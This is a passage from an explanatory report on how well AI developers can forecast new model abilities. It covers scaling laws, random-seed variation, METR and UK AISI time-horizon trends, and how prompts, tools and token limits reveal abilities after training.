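If p, the chance of learning a given part of a task at each training step, is 1%, a model has a 63% chance of having learned that part after 100 steps and a 95% chance after 300. For a task with ten parts, the chance of having learned all of them rises from 1% to 60% over the same period. The ability to do the whole task can therefore seem to appear suddenly, even though the model learns each part at an unremarkable pace.

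The scoring rule contributes to this jump. Okawa and colleagues multiplied the scores for shape, colour and size, and when they added them instead, progress looked smooth. The separate scores showed that colour was the missing part. The researchers also used photographs of faces, which they described by gender, smile and hair colour. There, the order of learning only partly followed the theory, because the model learned one new combination before it had mastered the ones in its training data.

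*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with an artificial language. The language had a grammar and rules about which words go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The researchers trained a small transformer to write sentences, unscramble them, and build them from given words. They generated new sentences at every training step, so the model could not memorise a fixed set.

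The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to always doing so. Its ability to unscramble sentences jumped shortly afterwards. The loss also fell suddenly at these points, so the scoring rule alone cannot explain the jumps. Lubana and colleagues suggest that when several tasks improve together, researchers should look for the structure the tasks share and test for it directly in later training runs.

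Lubana and colleagues also tried to predict when a jump would come. The language had 900 things and 18,000 properties, and the model saw only some of the valid pairs. To judge the rest, it had to infer which things were of the same type. They compared this to percolation, in which random links join up into a network. If a line connects a thing and a property whenever they appear together, the lines at first form many small clusters. Past a threshold, a large share of these join into one big cluster, and the model can infer that a lawyer can jump because lawyers and men share other properties. For E things and K properties, the threshold is about √(E × K) lines. With 100 things and 400 properties, that is only 200 of the 40,000 possible pairs.

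The theory predicts that the training needed grows with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should take twice as long. The timing of the jump in the model's ability to match things with properties followed this rule well. But with four times as many properties, the model took about eight times as long to learn to unscramble sentences about them, and the researchers could not explain why. They had written the language and knew every rule in it, yet they could not predict when a closely related ability would appear. Developers who train models on internet text know far less about what there is to learn from it.

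### Training the same model many times

These theories all describe a typical training run, but runs also differ by chance. Each has a random seed, a number that fixes the starting parameters and usually the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured how much the seed matters. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They used 200 seeds for each network size, and 250 for a counting task.

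At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. This split remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. There was also a real threshold in depth or width, below which no runs were highly successful. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

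Baherwani and colleagues found the same kind of chance variation in language models, using ten random seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia. On a simple task that required copying an earlier pattern, all ten models succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also tended to learn the task earlier in training. Performance jumped when the models learned where to direct their attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. To test the cause, the researchers took the attention patterns from a copy of a model that had just learned a task and inserted them into the previous saved copy, which could then do most of the task. This intervention is stronger evidence about the cause than a correlation would be.

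Zhao and colleagues also ran a more realistic test using MMLU exam questions. Training language models from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they took models from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained them again. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above 25%. Since guessing gives 25%, the split mostly separates models that had relearned how to answer in the multiple-choice format from models that had not, and is weaker evidence of whether they knew the answers.

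The loss on general training text varied smoothly around a single value across all 80 runs, with no such split. A developer who looked only at this loss could not have told which models had learned the format.

### What one training run can show

Suppose that a run which learns some ability scores 95% on a test of it, and a run which doesn't scores 10%. If 20% of runs learn it, the average is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 10 = 27%, a score that no single run gets. Larger models learn it more often:

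| Share of runs that learn the ability | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 10% |
| 40% | 44% | 10% |
| 60% | 61% | 95% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

The average rises by 17 points at each step, which would be easy to extrapolate, but a developer who trains only one model at each size doesn't see the average. If the developer trains one model at the size where 20% of runs succeed and another at the size where 80% do, there is a 64% chance that the score jumps from 10% to 95%, a 32% chance that it doesn't change, and a 4% chance that it falls from 95% to 10%. All three outcomes are consistent with the same gradual trend. In their counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes in which wider networks did worse on average because fewer of them succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving.

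Developers can get some warning of this by training a small model several times. If 20% of runs succeed at some affordable size, 14 runs give a better than 95% chance of at least one success, which would suggest that larger models will probably acquire the ability. This method works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test and that small models can learn. Developers also cannot use it to predict whether the one expensive run will produce the ability. If that run is near the threshold, they can find out only by testing the finished model.

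Averages over many benchmarks can make this kind of chance variation look unimportant. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the same language model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But the baseline's score on a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6 points, enough to change whether the method being tested seemed to help or hurt. Three runs would also usually miss an outcome that happens one time in ten. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work that trained Pythia-style models repeatedly and found that training was broadly stable, with some outliers.

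### From small models to large ones

Applying these results to frontier models, including those on grokking, takes some care. In the classic grokking experiments, a network trains repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, whereas a language model sees most of its text about once. Lubana and colleagues therefore doubt that explanations based on perfect memorisation followed by generalisation apply to language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea to models of 35 to 130 million parameters by comparing grammar questions whose key phrases appeared in the training text with questions whose phrases did not.

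The largest test of grokking here is *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), which followed a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. Delayed generalisation occurred at different times for different groups of data, so an overall score would tend to obscure the separate transitions. The paper also proposes two internal measures that track generalisation during training without test questions and with almost no extra computation. Unlike Nanda and colleagues' measures, they can be used without first working out the model's method. They indicate that the model is generalising, but a developer would need more information to identify the new ability.

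Studies of real language models also give some support to the idea that skills build on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites two from the same year. In one, copies of language models saved during training showed that the models could do component tasks before composite ones. The other measured the loss separately for groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. A developer who saves copies during training could therefore watch for the components of a worrying ability, if someone has worked out what they are.

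The results about chance are the hardest to check in frontier models, because nobody trains the same one 80 times. In both experiments with language models, larger models learned the tasks more reliably, so chance probably matters little for tasks that are easily within a frontier model's ability. It should matter most for tasks at the edge of what the model can do, which are also the ones developers most want to predict. This is an extrapolation from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the experiments included reinforcement learning.

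## Tests of whether new abilities can be forecast

A forecast made before a model is trained tests developers' ability to predict capabilities more directly than old test scores or experiments on small models do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that developers can predict a model's loss but not its particular abilities.

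They reason that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so the model can improve quickly at that task while its average loss hardly changes. They compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Besides three-digit addition, they cite a family of Google models that write short programs. The share of working programs rose from 6% to 13% between the 68-billion-parameter and 138-billion-parameter versions, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

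Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic were worried because predictable loss makes it less risky to invest in larger models, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what those models will do once people use them. But their examples of sudden abilities came from earlier papers and were observations made after the fact, not failed forecasts.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

A year later, OpenAI published the results of an actual forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4 and used them to predict GPT-4's loss on its internal computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the curve

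L(C) = a·C^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove, and a and b are constants (b is negative). The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and it was very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write functions in the programming language Python. It used the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. Averaged over a group of problems, the logarithm of the pass rate approximately followed

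−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose that a small model solves a group of equally hard problems in 1% of its attempts, and that every tenfold increase in computing power halves the left-hand side. Three such increases would raise the pass rate to 10%, 32% and 56%. A small model's rare successes can therefore show how well a model with 1,000 times its computing power will do.

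OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. The small models were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

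These were real forecasts from much smaller models, but only of abilities that those models already had. The method works on problems that every model in the series solves at least once in many attempts, so it could not have predicted when GPT-4 would solve a kind of problem that none of the smaller models had solved.

OpenAI also found a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the solved examples in the prompt are misleading, because in all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost. The final question breaks this pattern. If someone paid $50 for a 10% chance of $100 and happened to win, it was still a bad bet, because that chance was worth only $10 on average. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did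 better, so anyone extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

One advantage of HumanEval is that a model can try each problem many times. Many other benchmarks are multiple-choice, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* attributes much of the difficulty of predicting those scores to the incorrect answer options.

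Suppose a small model answering a multiple-choice question gives the right option a probability of 1% and each of three wrong options 0.5%, with the rest going to tokens that are not options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the right option 10% but gives one wrong option 15%, so it gets the question wrong. The right answer has become ten times as probable, and the loss on it has halved from 4.6 to 2.3, but the score has fallen from one to zero. To predict the score, a developer would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

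The researchers measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On one set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer rose with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75, for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, the correlation was that strong for only 40% of the questions. Accuracy followed training compute even less closely. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

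Smoother scoring does not solve this problem. The Brier score did little to help because it also depends on the probability a model assigns to each wrong answer. The researchers suggest that scaling laws for these probabilities might be possible.

### Predicting one test from others

Another approach uses models that developers have already released. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. The second mostly reflected reasoning and the third programming.

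Within each family, these numbers rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same computing power. If S stands for the three numbers, then

S = θ·log(C) + ν

error rate on a new task = σ(β·S + α)

where θ and ν depend on the family, β and α depend on the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. With only three or four models to look at, a steep middle can look like a jump.

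Ruan and colleagues fitted these curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. They could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where scores would rise sharply on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They also used the scores of much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, taking actions over many steps. They published their formulas in May 2024, and by September they had checked them against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and found that the predictions held up.

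This is good evidence that sudden-looking abilities can follow a regular pattern. But the researchers predicted a new model's score on one test from its scores on other tests, so the model had to be trained first. To forecast the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, a developer must also predict S from the planned computing power, and a change in training methods can alter that relationship. The method also needs a few models that already do slightly better than chance. A skill that has little in common with the standard benchmarks may not follow the same curve.

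### Fine-tuning as an early sign

When every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no upward trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got some information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance earlier in their development than models given only a few examples in a prompt, and more fine-tuning data makes this happen even earlier.

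Snell and colleagues describe a model's score as

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's training loss, B is the score it would get without any real ability, E is the loss at which it begins to improve, and A is how quickly it improves after that. They measured how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, and fitted the curve

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. They then extended this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives a forecast of the loss at which a model will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

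They fitted the curve on saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most capable of the small copies to see how early the forecast still worked. The answer was much less impressive than OpenAI's results for GPT-4:

| Forecast | Performance of the smaller models | How far ahead, in training compute |
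|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | Already measurable | 10,000 times |
| GPT-4's pass rate on some coding problems | Occasional success | 1,000 times |
| Start of improvement on MMLU | Near chance | 4.3 times |
| Start of improvement on school mathematics | Near zero | 3.9 times |
| Start of improvement on judging grammar | Near chance | 2.3 times |
| Start of improvement on common-sense questions | Near chance | 1.9 times |

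The method might do worse on a new task, because the larger models in this experiment already existed and the researchers compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks. They also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS, of which even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved 0.16%. They predicted that models of this kind would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but they had no larger model to test this on.

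The method has a practical drawback for dangerous abilities, because the developer would have to obtain examples of the ability and train a model on them. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which may have to combine many skills.

### How often the forecasts work

Successful forecasts do not show how often developers can rely on these methods. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* reports that only 39% of the tasks it examined improved predictably enough to extrapolate, and that the others included popular benchmarks.

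A regular trend can also disappear when researchers change a detail of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell as loss decreased in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details. In another comparison, which of two training datasets seemed better depended on the text used to measure loss. The researchers acknowledge that this unreliability may be due to current practice and that better techniques could reduce it.

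Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss get similar test scores, whatever their size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that this also holds for models with different architectures or ways of splitting text into tokens, provided that they learned from the same data. Loss is therefore more useful for forecasting when a developer makes a larger version of an existing model than when the developer also changes the data.

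Researchers at Stanford have borrowed a method from educational testing. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question separately. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(d·(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and d measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If d is 1, a model one unit better has a 73% chance. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) compares the approach to the SAT, the American university entrance test. A computer can choose each question to suit the model's ability so far, so fewer questions are enough.

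Truong and colleagues tested whether smaller models could be used to predict which of two training datasets would give the better billion-parameter model, using 6,612 saved copies of models with up to a billion parameters. With 50 questions per benchmark, their method did as well as the usual one or better on seven of ten benchmarks. It found no predictive trend on the other three. The questions on those three were almost equally difficult, so the answers revealed little about differences in ability.

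The method can also predict scores on hard questions from a model's answers to easy ones. But the researchers first have to estimate the difficulty of the hard questions from other models' answers, so the method works only for established benchmarks and cannot give early warning of an ability that no model has shown. It also reduces the amount of testing needed, but not the amount of training for the smaller models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that benchmark data often differ from the human test results for which statisticians developed these methods.

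### Time horizons

These methods try to predict scores on particular benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes another problem with using benchmarks for long-term forecasts. Models soon get almost everything right, and researchers then replace the benchmark with a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure that can span several benchmarks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

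P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and β is 1. The model would then complete half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon would be an hour, but its 80% horizon only 15 minutes.

A horizon of an hour applies only to tasks like those in the test, not to everything a person can do in an hour. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks were often unrealistic and that the people it timed were a small and biased sample. A computer could score every task, few tasks penalised mistakes, and none involved working with other agents.

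The trend has continued, but not at a constant rate. Before 2024, time horizons roughly tripled each year. The best models of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, so that rate implied about 6 hours by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling about every 3.6 months. Assuming a doubling every four months would have given a forecast of 32 hours, which is much closer. The comparison is rough because METR has added new and harder tasks, but it shows that a forecast depended heavily on which part of the trend the forecaster extended.

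The same update included tasks that are harder to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks would not have predicted either result.

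Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is larger in practice. Internal OpenAI data suggest that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks its models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's trend had implied. This is evidence against using METR's horizons to forecast performance at work, but it doesn't show that the trend on METR's own tasks was wrong.

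### A government forecast that changed within months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses time horizons to track progress in cyberattack skills. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

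In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The first estimate implies almost a threefold increase in a year, and the second almost a sixfold one. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

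The tests had too few long tasks to measure these two models well. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI therefore knew the models were above the trend, but not by how much. It had also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, including few of the longest ones, and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

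AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI calls the limit relatively low, and allows up to 100 million tokens when models attack its simulated company networks.

AISI checked whether its estimate depended on a single model by leaving out each model before Mythos Preview in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software results. So the direction and rough speed of progress are well supported, although the trend did not predict the next two models.

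Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work. In a review of comparisons with human effort, METR points out that some will no longer give a number if models come to beat people at every level of spending.

### Scores that start near zero

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard test setup (discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

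In March, a forecaster had only scores near zero, which were compatible with success in eight months or in eight years. The general trend suggested that models would get better at reasoning, but not when they would master this test. A forecaster would also have had to specify the setup, because it changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points.

Human forecasters can use more than a curve, since they may know about a new training method or have seen an unreleased model. Recent forecasts of AI progress have still been wrong in both directions. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that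 year, and that METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration. METR's estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and the low end of that range equals Greenblatt's highest figure.

AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, was too slow in one forecast and too fast in another. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, while Naam finds that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real tasks that models would be able to do. These are a few prominent cases and not a systematic record, so they are weak evidence of how accurate forecasters usually are.

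### Broad trends and particular skills

Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than individual scores, as Ganguli and colleagues argued. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview was not far off the trend on this broader index, although it had pushed METR's time-horizon tests to their limit.

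But broad trends can also change speed. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, mostly in programming and mathematics. A curve based only on training compute could not have accounted for a method that developers had not yet adopted. Anthropic's evidence to METR included test scores for every model the company had built, and Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the trend in these scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. Extending the earlier trend would have correctly predicted that models would improve, but underestimated how much.

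A correct forecast of an index score also doesn't show what a model can do in a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models, which then had the highest scores on Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Developers can therefore forecast loss very well, at least when their training methods and data change little. They can forecast broad indices fairly well over short periods, and some individual skills once smaller models have begun to show them. There is much weaker evidence that they can forecast a specific dangerous skill that no model has yet shown. The best result here is a forecast of performance on ordinary benchmarks for models trained with about four times as much compute.

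It is even harder to forecast when an ability will arrive. Suppose a government is worried about models that can carry out 64-hour cyberattacks, and the current horizon is one hour, which is six doublings away. Under AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time, reaching 64 hours would take four years. Under its February 2026 estimate, it would take a little over two years and four months. Three months of new evidence would have brought the date forward by about 20 months, and progress with the next two models was faster than either estimate.

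## Abilities and behaviour discovered after training

Developers who cannot forecast an ability can still look for it once they have trained the model. This is hard because a model's test score depends on the prompt, the tools it can use and how long it can work. Developers and users therefore keep finding new abilities, and sometimes unintended behaviour, after training ends.

### Better prompts and tools

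Kojima, Gu and colleagues got much better results from existing models by adding one sentence to the prompt (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). They gave arithmetic word problems to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, and started its answer with "Let's think step by step". The model continued with some reasoning, and they then prompted it again for the final answer. Accuracy on MultiArith, a set of problems that take several steps, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

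As with GPT-2's summaries, the model already had the ability, but the ordinary prompt had not drawn it out. Eight solved examples with written reasoning raised the MultiArith score even higher, to 93%. With Google's PaLM, the extra sentence raised the GSM8K score from 12.5% to 43%, and also taking the most common of several answers raised it to 70.1%.

The sentence helped mainly on problems with several steps and made little difference on two simpler sets of arithmetic problems. On StrategyQA, a common-sense test, most of the apparent gain came from a poor starting prompt. The score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the added sentence, but a plain prompt ending in "The answer is" scored 54.3% without any reasoning.

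A year later, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. They reviewed techniques that included prompts, tools such as web browsers, programs that divide a task among copies of a model, and ways of choosing the best of many answers. For each technique they estimated a "compute-equivalent gain",

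CEG = C′/C

where C is the computing power that went into training the model, and C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing power of the original training.

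Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Many more organisations can afford 1% of that, or $500,000, so people other than the developer can add to a model's abilities after its release. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by taking precautions before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

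These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains apply to only one kind of task, whereas more training improves most abilities. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so the 2023 figures don't show how much current models could still improve after training.

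### Longer attempts

Models that reason and use tools can benefit from working longer. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit using 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For two cybersecurity tests, the researchers reused AISI's earlier results, which covered ten models on one test and five on the other.

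The researchers made three simple changes to the usual way of testing:

- They raised the limit on each attempt to between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
- When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model had written.
- In the main experiment, the model could submit up to 999 answers instead of one. In half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the software had saved it.

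The token limits cover what a model reads as well as what it writes. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of history before every step will use up 10 million tokens in about 100 steps.

McFadyen and colleagues plotted each model's performance as a curve,

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · [κᵢ ≤ t]

where N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the best score that attempt i reached, and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used by then. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For a task that a model either solves or doesn't, S(t) is the share of attempts that had produced a right answer by the time they had used t tokens.

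The gains from exceeding the usual limits differed greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in this study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
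| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages are imprecise, with reported spreads of 10 and 11 points, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering are small partly because testers already allow many tokens there. For TerminalBench, the new limit was only about a third higher than the highest usual limit, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. AISI's companion post, *More compute, more capability*, instead compares scores at 1 million and 10 million tokens and finds a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

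Extra computing power can appear useless on HealthBench, depending on how testers use it. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The share rose by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, because a model needs a long attempt to make progress on those tasks.

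These results measure whether a model can produce a right answer, even if a user would not end up with it. S(t) can never fall, because an attempt still counts as a success if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer from attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The distinction matters less for a cyberattack, where the attacker can see whether it worked, than for medical advice, where a patient may be unable to tell which of ten answers is best.

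### Newer models and larger limits

Before late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed the results of cybersecurity tests much, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Many models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that newer models could make good use of token limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60.

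McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations of models, counting a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its attempts succeeded. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the study, solved those tasks more reliably on five, and needed fewer tokens on only four. On the cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so testing with a low token limit understates their ability more than it does that of older models.

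The token limit used in testing also affects forecasts. When AISI raised the limit in its cyberattack tests from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the estimated time horizon of the best current models, at an 80% success rate, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across models from the past year became about 60% steeper. If a trend doubles every 4.7 months, making it 60% steeper shortens the doubling time to about three months.

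Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time it takes a skilled person. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI has tested this relationship only in cybersecurity and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a lot.

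Raising the token limit can change which model scores highest. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four openly available models with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens per question. On GSM8K with 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B came first with 62.4%, against 48.6% for GPT-OSS 20B. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with about 95%. McFadyen and colleagues, who tested larger models with much higher limits, do not report a change in the order of the models.

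Some of these reversals are weak evidence about reasoning. A model that writes long answers may run out of tokens before finishing, and the leader at the highest limit was ahead by only one point on a science test of 198 questions. But more tokens can also make answers worse. After excluding unfinished answers, Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that models gave a right answer at one limit and a wrong one at a higher limit on roughly 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and test.

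Developers are not always surprised when a higher limit improves a score. They know that more computing power often helps, and that a score still rising at the end of a test is a warning that the model may be capable of more. AISI is working on ways to predict results at high limits from attempts that use less computing power. Still, the evidence shows that a low score at one limit is a poor reason to believe that a model lacks an ability.

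### Google's Bengali claim

Case reports provide more direct evidence of surprise, but the strength of that evidence depends on the details. Quartz reported on an interview with Google executives that the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast on April 16, 2023. James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that after very little prompting in Bengali, one of Google's models could translate "all of Bengali". The presenter said the model had adapted on its own to a language it had not been trained to know.

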